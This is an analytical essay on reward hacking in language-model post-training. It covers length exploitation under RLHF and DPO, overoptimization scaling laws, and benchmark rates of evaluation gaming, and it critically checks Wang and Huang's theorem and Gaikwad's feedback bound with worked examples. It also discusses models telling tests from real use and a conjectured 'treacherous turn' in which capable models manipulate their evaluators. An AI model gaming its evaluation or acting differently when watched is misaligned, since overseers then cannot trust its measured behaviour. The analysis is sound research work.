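# When formal alignment results generalize across training methods and to real systems

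## Training methods, formal results and three kinds of generalization

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage, the model may continue a question instead of answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains how these later stages turn the model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The methods that follow rely on a person or an automated system to judge answers the model writes itself.

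Those judgements stand in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to satisfy the judge without doing what the developer wants. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, call this reward hacking. Many have measured it in particular models, and a few have tried to prove that it must occur whichever method trains the model. If such a proof applies to real systems, changing the training method will not eliminate reward hacking.

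### One pair of answers through three methods

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to clean a bathroom with bleach and vinegar together, and the model writes two answers. The short one says no, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and advises using only one of the two. The long one gives the same warning in its third paragraph, after remarks on household hygiene, and ends with advice about sponges. The short answer is better for the user, but assume seven out of ten people who compare the two pick the long one because it looks more thorough.

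Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a number. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model on the comparisons: a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one score, $r$. The usual rule for fitting it, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

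$$P(\text{long beats short}) = \sigma(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If seven in ten people prefer the long answer, the best fit puts its score about 0.85 above the short one's. Next the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from wandering off in search of score, the developer subtracts a penalty for drift. Training maximizes

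$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. Imagine that the two bleach answers are the only ones possible and that the starting model picks either with equal chance. With $\beta = 1$, the best trade-off gives the long answer a probability of 70 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gets more than 99.9 percent.

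Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the stored comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Seven of every ten comparisons favor the long answer, and three favor the short one. Under idealized conditions DPO ends at the same model as RLHF, but RLHF keeps generating new answers to score, while standard DPO uses a fixed set. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) also point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's formula enforces the limit on drift only at the optimal solution, not during the training that leads there.

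Constitutional AI uses a model for part of the judging. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote down about ten principles in ordinary language. In the supervised stage, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a principle and rewrites it, often several times, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model receives two answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question. Its choices replace human comparisons for harmlessness, while humans still label helpfulness. As in RLHF, the researchers then train a reward model, which they call a preference model, and use its score for reinforcement learning. For the bleach question, a principle might ask which answer is less likely to get someone hurt. A careful judge would pick the short answer, but a judge that shared the human raters' weakness for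 thoroughness would pick the longer one.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

RLHF, Constitutional AI and DPO all train a model to raise a proxy reward, which is a score that stands in for the true objective. In RLHF and Constitutional AI, the proxy reward is the reward model's output. DPO has no separate reward model, but the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the starting model's serves as the proxy reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to track. For example, if longer answers score higher, a model can raise its reward by padding its answers.

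Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced most of the reward gained in RLHF to longer outputs. They then rewarded only length and reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brings over supervised fine-tuning. Since length alone produced most of the measured improvement, the evaluation may also be biased towards longer answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that models tend to favour longer answers, as people do, so comparisons from an AI judge probably carry the bias too. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) documents the same exploitation of length in DPO, on two standard sets of human feedback and across a range of training settings. Developers still guard against it; the recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, reduces the reward for over-length answers during RLHF.

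To observe reward hacking, an experimenter needs a trusted second score, called a gold reward, that stands for the true objective and is never optimized in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) created an artificial one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by taking a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs to serve as proxies. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

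In these runs, the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the drift penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might change this. The gold reward is itself a model, so the falling curve shows a gap between two reward models, and only by analogy a gap between a reward model and what people want.

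### "This must happen" and "this was measured"

A formal result is a statement about trained AI systems that is proved from explicit assumptions, without experiments. As a toy example, assume that an answer's score equals its correctness plus a small bonus for every word, that for any answer below the word limit there is a longer one that is just as correct, and that training ends with the model giving the highest-scoring answer. The model's answer must then reach the word limit, because otherwise an equally correct, longer answer would score higher. The proof doesn't use any details specific to RLHF or DPO, so the result applies to every training method that meets the assumptions.

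Whether a given training method meets the theorem's assumptions is an empirical question. The length penalty in *Rufus-Air*, for example, can cancel the bonus per word, and DPO on a fixed set of comparisons does not search for the highest-scoring answer. Measurements help identify cases where the assumptions are approximately true. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), models trained with PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, drifted towards the maximum length their settings allowed, much as the toy theorem predicts. A more conservative variant that uses several reward models produced shorter answers, so the theorem, though still true, is less relevant to that training run.

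The conclusion of a formal result has to hold only when its conditions are met. A measurement doesn't depend on such conditions, but it covers only the model, data and amount of training that were tested. Readers go wrong when they treat a formal conclusion as certain and forget its conditions.

The running example is a theorem from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). Wang and Huang adapt an economic model of incentives and prove from a handful of axioms that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out. They state that the result holds for RLHF, DPO, Constitutional AI and other methods, and leave experimental tests to future work.

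### Three kinds of generalization

A laboratory finding that RLHF degraded one 1.2-billion-parameter model must generalize in three separate ways to support the claim that "models trained on feedback learn to game it". It must hold for other training methods, which use different data and follow a different optimization path. It must hold for other models, whether larger or from another family. It must also hold in deployed systems, which have real users and a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around the model).

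One kind of generalization can hold while another fails. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the drift penalty. They used GPT-4's judgments of the summaries as the gold reward.

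The extension to other methods held. Under all three, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also described the new curves:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality declined even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues concede that reward hacking is not well defined for such methods, so although the pattern of decline carried over from RLHF, its cause may be different.

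The result did not extend to other model sizes, at least not in how severe the decline was. The model with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was less prone to decline and showed little or none under IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that size made little difference under RLHF. Their language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from the start, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. That finding therefore did not carry over to the other training method. Two sizes are a small sample, though, and the two studies used different model families and gold rewards.

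In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that reward hacking keeps appearing because human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checkers all reduce a rich objective to a simple score. This gives some reason to expect hacking under every method, but the rate can still vary enormously. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of models that use tools, compares two DeepSeek models on identical tasks. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training centred on supervised fine-tuning, exploited the evaluation in 0.4 to 0.8 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 12 to 16 percent. The two share an architecture and pretraining data but differ in their whole post-training pipeline, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Even so, the gap is at least fifteenfold,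 which is consistent with a theorem that some hacking occurs under every method but not with the claim that the choice of method makes no difference.

### From experiments to deployed systems

Extending results to deployment raises a difficulty that the other two extensions lack, because a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, about the company's own alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A failure that researchers provoke in the laboratory also does not establish how often ordinary users will encounter it.

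Deployed models are also rarely trained with a single method. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of a modern recipe, and the open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in turn. The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks the answer, and dropped the KL penalty, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). NVIDIA used RLHF and verifiable rewards side by side for its Nemotron 3.5 Super model, routing each sample to a reward model or a checking program. It then trained specialist teacher models and distilled them into one student, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

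Developers of the best-known closed models disclose less, but what they do disclose is consistent with this pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the techniques used. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic says post-training aims to make the models behave in line with the values in a written constitution, and it also employs crowd workers to select preferred answers. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) attributes gains in alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

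Some systems are not trained with RLHF, DPO or Constitutional AI. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, skipping RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data. A proof that treats the three methods separately would not cover such a model. It would not automatically cover a pipeline that mixes methods either, since a later stage can strengthen or undo a habit, such as padding, that an earlier stage taught. To cover the systems now in use, a theorem needs assumptions that hold for the whole sequence of stages.

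## Checking what a theorem about every training method proves

Wang and Huang's theorem avoids the problem of mixed pipelines by describing only the finished model. The theorem assumes that the model has limited effort, that users care about several qualities of its work, and that an evaluation rewards some of those qualities. This setup comes from a 1991 theory of employment contracts.

### A worker with several tasks

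Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics, who prefer a flat salary, expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

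In the model, the worker chooses an effort $t_i$ for each task $i$ and bears a private cost $C(t)$. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate $\alpha_i$ for each unit of measured performance. The worker raises each effort until the pay for a little more of it equals its cost:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}$$

Holmstrom and Milgrom then focus on the case where cost depends only on total effort, so an extra hour costs the worker the same whichever task it goes to. The worker therefore spends the hour on the task that pays most, and an unpaid task gets no effort. They also assume that people are willing to do some work without an incentive, and that under a flat wage a worker will divide this effort as the employer asks.

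Their result is about which contract to write. If a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work is worthless, the best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from care. The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. For example, rewarding teachers for test scores becomes more attractive when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

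Researchers had applied this kind of economics to AI before Wang and Huang. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every situation, and argued that the gaps are fundamental rather than a result of poor engineering. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about such gaps for a robot whose reward depends on only some of the attributes a person values, in a world where limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to gain more of something the reward includes.

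The robot in that theorem pursues only the reward, whereas Wang and Huang allow a trained model to pursue both the reward and the person's real objective.

### Five axioms and one further assumption

Wang and Huang call their axioms "undeniable". The first is that quality has several dimensions, $N$ in all. The second is that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, where $K < N$. The third is that training makes the model's behaviour respond to the evaluation. The fourth is that the model has a finite budget of effort, $B$. The fifth, which matters only for their result about tools, is that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools the model can use.

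These axioms don't determine how the model divides its effort. For that, the proof needs a separate assumption: the model behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. If $w_i$ is the true weight of dimension $i$ and $r_i$ is the weight the evaluation gives it, the model's effective weight is

$$a_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

On an uncovered dimension, $r_i$ is zero, so only $(1-\lambda)w_i$ remains. The alignment gap $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the model acts on the true objective, to 1, where it acts only on the evaluation.

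This is a much stronger claim than any of the five axioms. It means that any part of the model's behaviour that does not follow the evaluation must follow the true objective, with every dimension in the right proportion. A model could satisfy all five axioms and still have different internal priorities.

The distortion index divides the effective weight by the true one:

$$D_i = \frac{a_i}{w_i} = \lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

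Every uncovered dimension therefore has the same index, $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the model gives each of them 70 percent of the weight it should.

### Why uncovered dimensions lose effort

Suppose that effort $e_i$ on a dimension produces quality $g(e_i)$, with diminishing returns, and that the first bit of effort on any dimension is extremely productive. The best allocation of the budget makes the last unit of effort equally valuable everywhere. If it were worth more on one dimension than on another, moving it would help. The trained model does the same with its own weights:

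$$w_i\, g'(e_i^{\text{best}}) = \mu_{\text{best}}, \qquad a_i\, g'(e_i^{\text{trained}}) = \mu_{\text{trained}}$$

Here $g'$ is the extra quality from a little more effort. Each $\mu$ is a budget multiplier, the value of one more unit of budget, measured in the first equation by the true weights and in the second by the model's. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{g'(e_i^{\text{trained}})}{g'(e_i^{\text{best}})} = \frac{\mu_{\text{trained}}/\mu_{\text{best}}}{D_i}$$

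Since $g'$ falls as effort rises, a dimension gets more than its best amount of effort exactly when $D_i$ exceeds $\mu_{\text{trained}}/\mu_{\text{best}}$, and less when $D_i$ is below it.

Both allocations use the same budget, so if one dimension gains effort, another must lose it. The ratio must therefore lie between the lowest $D$ and the highest. Uncovered dimensions have the lowest $D$, because any positive reward raises a covered dimension's $D$ above $1-\lambda$. So every uncovered dimension gets too little effort, which is Wang and Huang's main result, Proposition 1.

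The argument is valid. It needs $\lambda$ above zero, a positive reward on at least one covered dimension and no negative rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose users care equally about the thoroughness, clarity and accuracy of a model's answers. The evaluation rewards thoroughness heavily and clarity a little too much, and ignores accuracy. Quality on each dimension is the square root of effort, the budget is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The effort on each dimension is then proportional to the square of its effective weight.

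| Dimension | True weight | Reward | Effective weight | $D$ | Best effort | Trained effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 |

The effort spent on accuracy falls by about 90 percent, as the theorem predicts. Total quality, measured with the true weights, falls 14 percent, from 3 to 2.59.

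Under Corollary 1(b), a model over-invests in a dimension whose reward is above its true weight. Clarity has a reward of 1.5 and a true weight of 1, so its index of 1.25 should signal over-investment, but it loses 42 percent of its effort. The dividing line is 1 in the corollary, but in the proof it is the ratio of the two budget multipliers, 0.82 and 0.5, which is about 1.64. Clarity loses effort because thoroughness draws on the same budget and is over-rewarded by much more.

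The dividing line can also fall below 1. If the evaluation rewarded only thoroughness, at 0.5, which is half its true weight, the index for thoroughness would be 0.75. Effort on thoroughness would still rise from 1 to 1.59, because the other two dimensions would have an index of only 0.5.

The ranking of dimensions in Corollary 1(a) requires the true weights to be equal. In that case, the dimension with the larger reward also has the larger index $D$ and gains more effort. But if the true weights are 2, 1 and 2, the rewards are 4, 3 and 0, and the budget is 9, thoroughness has a larger reward than clarity but a smaller index (1.5 against 2). Thoroughness also gains more effort, 1.79 units against 1.57, although clarity gains more in proportion to what it had. A developer who ranked the dimensions by index would therefore get a different order than by reward, and would not see which dimension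 had gained the most effort.

These errors are easy to repair, but the repair weakens one of the benefits the paper claims. Wang and Huang say the index predicts the direction and severity of hacking on each dimension before deployment, because developers can inspect a reward model and compute its weights. But to find the correct dividing line, a developer also needs $\lambda$, the shape of $g$ and the true weight of every dimension, including the uncovered ones, and can't get any of these by inspecting a reward model. Without them, a developer can predict only that the dimension with the highest index gains effort and the one with the lowest loses it.

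### A fixed budget and faithful priorities

If every reward in the worked example is set to zero, the effective weights are all 0.5 and the trained model divides its effort perfectly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, employers offer incentives because workers would otherwise do too little, so a bonus has the benefit of increasing effort, which can be weighed against the distortion it causes. In Wang and Huang's setup, the trained model always uses its whole effort budget, so rewards can only change how that effort is divided. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether training against an imperfect evaluation does more good than harm.

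If training also makes a model work harder or more capably, that benefit could easily outweigh the harm from the distorted weights. In the worked example, raising the budget from 3 to just over 4 brings total quality back to 3 with the same distorted weights. Accuracy would still get far too little effort, but users would be no worse off overall than if the smaller budget were allocated ideally.

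Some evidence suggests that models don't always make their full effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with and without an added instruction stressing how important it was to perform well. The instruction improved the output in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Across all 28, judges preferred the version written with the instruction in 76.8 percent of paired comparisons. The judges compared overall quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra effort improved qualities that training had neglected.

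The assumption about internal priorities matters even more. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, analyse a manager who divides a fixed resource between two goals, one of which the firm measures much better than the other. They find that the firm can do best by hiring someone who cares more than the firm does about the badly measured goal, because this bias offsets the bonus's incentive to favour the well-measured one.

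The same thing can happen in the worked example. If the internal weights change from 1, 1 and 1 to 1 for thoroughness, 3.5 for clarity and 5 for accuracy, while the rewards and $\lambda$ stay the same, all three effective weights become 2.5 and effort returns to 1, 1 and 1. The evaluation still ignores accuracy, but accuracy no longer suffers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out such a model by assumption, but it shows that a model doesn't necessarily neglect what the evaluation leaves out. A developer might not be able to instil the right bias, since they would need to know roughly how large the distortion was.

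Wang and Huang consider cases where their simplest assumptions fail. They accept that work on a covered dimension can improve an uncovered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, but say this reduces the distortion but does not remove it. For objectives that are not simple weighted sums, they replace the weights with local slopes and say that all their results hold near the equilibrium.

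That last claim is too strong. Suppose clarity is worth more when an answer is thorough, so that the true value is $4\sqrt{q_1q_2} + 4q_3$, where $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. Keep the square roots and $\lambda = 0.5$, and let the budget be 6. The best efforts are then 1, 1 and 4. If the reward covers thoroughness alone, with a weight of 1, the efforts become about 1.62, 1.04 and 3.34. Although the reward doesn't cover clarity, clarity gets slightly more effort than it should, because the extra thoroughness makes it more valuable. The added effort on thoroughness and clarity is taken from accuracy.

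### A single score can cover everything

Wang and Huang say their result holds for any evaluation architecture with fewer dimensions than quality has. A counterexample shows that having fewer dimensions is not enough for the result to hold. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example combines the three dimensions of quality into one number, equal to thoroughness plus clarity plus accuracy. Each effective weight is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, so the model keeps the best allocation. Doubling the score doesn't change the allocation either, because it raises all the effective weights equally.

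Economists had already worked out why. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews a model in which an employer pays for a single performance measure that depends on several actions. The measure's usefulness depends on the angle between two vectors, the actions' effects on the measure and their effects on what the employer wants. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) turns the angle into an index from 0 to 1 and shows that a measure with the employer's own weights scores 1, even when the tasks affect each other's costs.

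The square-root example obeys a similar rule. The trained model achieves a share of the best possible quality equal to the cosine of the angle between its effective weights and the true ones:

$$\frac{\text{quality achieved}}{\text{best quality}} = \cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

For the weights in the table, this is 0.864, which matches the 14 percent loss found above. The number of scores the evaluator produces doesn't appear in the formula.

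Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one holistic score could judge everything at once. They reply that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback, however complex the network that produces it. The model can improve only in the direction that raises the score fastest, and every perpendicular direction is "uncontrolled". They conclude that a single score loses the most information of all.

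A model can improve a total score without a list of the separate qualities that make it up, even though nobody can recover that list from the total. If the score is the true objective, a small step at right angles to its steepest direction leaves the true objective unchanged to a first approximation, so nothing in that direction needs to be controlled. The lost information would help a developer diagnose what was wrong with an answer, but losing it doesn't harm the optimization unless the score's steepest direction is wrong for the true objective.

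The reply also changes what $K$ means. In the proof, $K$ must be the number of dimensions that the evaluation rewards, but in the reply it is the number of scores the evaluator produces, which is 1 for an ordinary reward model. Yet in Wang and Huang's own procedure for assessing a system, developers use a reward model's gradients to work out its weight on each quality dimension, which only makes sense if one score can cover several dimensions.

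Real reward models seem to work this way. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for inspecting reward models and applies it to Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model that gives each answer one score. On pairs of answers from a standard benchmark, the average gap between the two scores was 6.4 points for pairs about helpfulness, 9.4 for safety, 4.5 for correctness and 5.2 for verbosity. These gaps make it hard to argue that a single score can reflect only one quality, though they don't prove that the model tracks each quality itself, because the pairs may differ in other ways too.

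Nadaf's software also includes a "distortion index" credited to Wang and Huang, but this version estimates how well a set of test questions covers each dimension and reports the shortfall. Neglected dimensions therefore have high values, whereas they have low values in Wang and Huang's formula. Nadaf's version also leaves out $\lambda$ and the true weights, so results from one index can't be treated as results about the other.

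No developer has a score equal to the true objective, but the counterexample still shows that Proposition 1 depends on the evaluator omitting whole dimensions. If the evaluator covers every dimension but with the wrong weights, the same proof implies instead that some dimension loses effort unless the rewards are proportional to the true weights. That dimension might be one the evaluator measures and rewards, like clarity in the worked example.

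This weaker result resembles an older theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. When the set of possible behaviours is rich enough, every proxy is hackable unless it rates all behaviours alike or is equivalent to the true reward. When the set is finite, other unhackable proxies generally exist. Neither result depends on how many dimensions the proxy has.

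### Does hacking grow without bound as tools are added?

Wang and Huang's second main result, Proposition 2, concerns agents that use tools such as search engines, code interpreters and email. Any two tools can interact, and the fifth axiom is that at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs create a new dimension of quality. $T$ tools therefore create at least $\alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions. Covering each one takes at least a fixed amount of engineering effort. If the effort put into evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions covered must shrink towards zero.

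The arithmetic is correct. Suppose every pair of tools adds a dimension and the developer can cover five dimensions per tool. Ten tools give 45 dimensions, all of which the developer can cover, but 1,000 tools give 499,500, of which the developer can cover about 1%. The conclusion depends on each interaction needing its own evaluation. The result of a single test of whether the agent completed the user's task can reflect many interactions at once. Wang and Huang answer this objection with their argument about holistic scores.

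They then conclude that hacking becomes more severe "without bound". To get from falling coverage to worse hacking, their proof incorrectly assumes that distortion always increases as coverage falls. In the table below, every dimension has a true weight of 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and quality is again the square root of effort. The last two columns give the loss as a share of the best possible quality. In one, each covered dimension has a reward of 4 when coverage is incomplete. In the other, the developer spreads a fixed total reward, equal to the sum of the true weights, over the covered dimensions.

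| Tools | Quality dimensions | Share covered | Loss, reward of 4 each | Loss, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10% | 24% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1% | 7% | 80% |

When each covered dimension has a reward of 4, the loss peaks at about 25 percent when the evaluation covers a sixth of the dimensions, then shrinks as coverage falls further. The few covered dimensions still attract too much effort, but they can draw only a limited amount away from the many uncovered ones. An uncovered dimension gets 71 percent less effort than it should at 10 percent coverage, and 19 percent less at 1 percent coverage. If the total reward is fixed instead, the reward per covered dimension grows as coverage falls, and the loss keeps rising. The coverage ratio alone therefore doesn't determine whether the loss shrinks or keeps rising.

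Neither loss can exceed 100 percent, and the distortion index of an uncovered dimension stays at $1-\lambda$ however many tools there are. The absolute loss in the last column grows without limit, but only because the best possible total also grows with the number of dimensions. Adding tools may well make agents harder to evaluate, and the theorem proves this under its cost assumptions. It does not prove that hacking must keep getting worse.

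The same mistake undermines Corollary 2, which says that better coverage and a smaller $\lambda$ are complements, so that reducing $\lambda$ helps most when coverage is poor. In the case with a reward of 4 each and a fixed number of dimensions, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to zero recovers about 24 percent of the best possible quality when coverage is 10 percent, but only 7 percent when coverage is 1 percent.

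### Two conjectures about more capable models

Wang and Huang also consider a case where the evaluation doesn't stay fixed, because the model spends some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that this benefits the model once its capability passes a threshold, but never before. Past that threshold, they also conjecture, a more capable model may leave its users worse off, because the damage to the evaluation outweighs the better work. They call this an economic version of the "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that an AI system might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong.

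Wang and Huang state that they have not proved either conjecture, so the paper supports the claim that capable models will manipulate their evaluators only as a hypothesis. Their partial argument is that effort spent on real work is extremely valuable when the budget is small and less so when it is large, so at some point manipulation becomes the better use of the next unit of effort. That would show that the benefit of manipulation rises above that of honest work at some point, but not that it stays there. It could fall below and rise again, in which case there would be no single threshold. Wang and Huang acknowledge that they would need to rule this out.

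### No training method appears in the model

With these corrections, the theorem still holds for a model that divides a fixed budget of effort among separate qualities with diminishing returns, partly following an evaluation and otherwise following the true objective in the right proportions. If the evaluation rewards some qualities and ignores others, the model will put too little effort into every ignored quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, makes the more cautious general claim that, with finite evaluation, omitted dimensions "can remain under-optimized".

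Wang and Huang's claim to cover every training method is true within their formal model, because nothing in it refers to a method. It has no preference data, loss function, drift penalty or sequence of training stages. A method can affect the result only through the effort budget, the rewards and $\lambda$. As with the toy theorem about answer length, the proof can't show that a model trained by a given method meets the assumptions.

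Training methods covered by the same theorem can still differ in how much quality they lose. Suppose that, with the budget and rewards from the worked example, one method produces a model with $\lambda = 0.5$ and another produces one with $\lambda = 0.1$. The second model's efforts are 1.41 for thoroughness, 0.92 for clarity and 0.67 for accuracy. Accuracy still gets too little effort, so the theorem holds for both models, although the first loses 14 percent of the best possible quality and the second about 1 percent.

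## Checking limits on what can be learned from feedback

Wang and Huang's theorem applies to every training method because its statement doesn't include the method. Other formal results are general because they show that the feedback itself doesn't contain enough information to determine what people want. If two situations produce the same feedback, every learning algorithm must treat them alike, even when they call for different behaviour. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accordingly describes alignment from human feedback as approximation under limited information.

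An information limit of this sort holds however the trained model behaves, and a better algorithm can't get around it, but it can disappear if the learner receives another type of data. The main thing to check is therefore which data the learner has in the proof. Wang and Huang's theorem is instead a model of behaviour, so its conclusion fails if trained models don't behave as it assumes, for instance because a model's internal priorities offset the gaps in the evaluation.

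### A bound that shrinks with every query

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies a learner whose feedback is biased in some contexts. A share $\alpha$ of contexts are "hard". The learner is in one of two possible worlds, $+$ and $-$, which have the same rewards in easy contexts but different rewards in hard ones. It sees up to $n$ contexts and can ask in each which of two actions is better. $\gamma$ is the average reward the learner would lose on hard contexts by following the best policy for the wrong world.

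The main theorem gives a minimum for the expected loss in whichever world turns out worse for the learner:

$$\text{loss} \ge \frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

The bias $\varepsilon$ is how far the label probabilities on hard contexts are from 50 percent. The proof treats $\kappa$ as the average evidence that one label from a hard context gives about which world the learner is in. About $n\alpha$ of the contexts are hard, so the total evidence is at most $n\alpha\kappa$. A standard inequality then gives a minimum chance of confusing the two worlds.

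Take $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, two of the values Gaikwad proposes for experiments. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.081.

| Queries | Minimum loss as a share of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | $6 \times 10^{-19}$ |

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only 5 percent of contexts are hard, $\gamma$ can't exceed 0.05. After 1,000 queries, the loss the theorem guarantees is at most about 0.0002 on the same 0-to-1 scale. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on 90,000 pairs of answers.

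The paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins", and the bound does stay above zero for any finite number of queries, but it soon becomes too small to matter. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a sizable gap to persist. It also doesn't show that the gap closes in practice, because a particular learner might do much worse than the bound.

### Identical labels in both worlds

The setup has a more basic problem. Gaikwad specifies that on hard contexts, the label favours the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in world $+$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in world $-$. The paper's synthetic example has two actions, and the better one in world $+$ is the worse one in world $-$. Suppose the actions are a concise answer and a padded one, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

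| World | Better answer | Chance that the label favours the better answer | Chance that the label favours the concise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+$ | Concise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $-$ | Padded | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The learner can observe only the last column, which is the same in both worlds, so each label provides zero evidence, not 0.081. A learner that always gives the concise answer loses nothing in world $+$ and all of $\gamma$ in world $-$. Always giving the padded answer reverses these losses. The safest policy is to toss a coin, which loses half of $\gamma$ in either world. No number of queries improves on this, so the word "always" would be justified here. Gaikwad's inequality still holds, but it greatly understates the loss.

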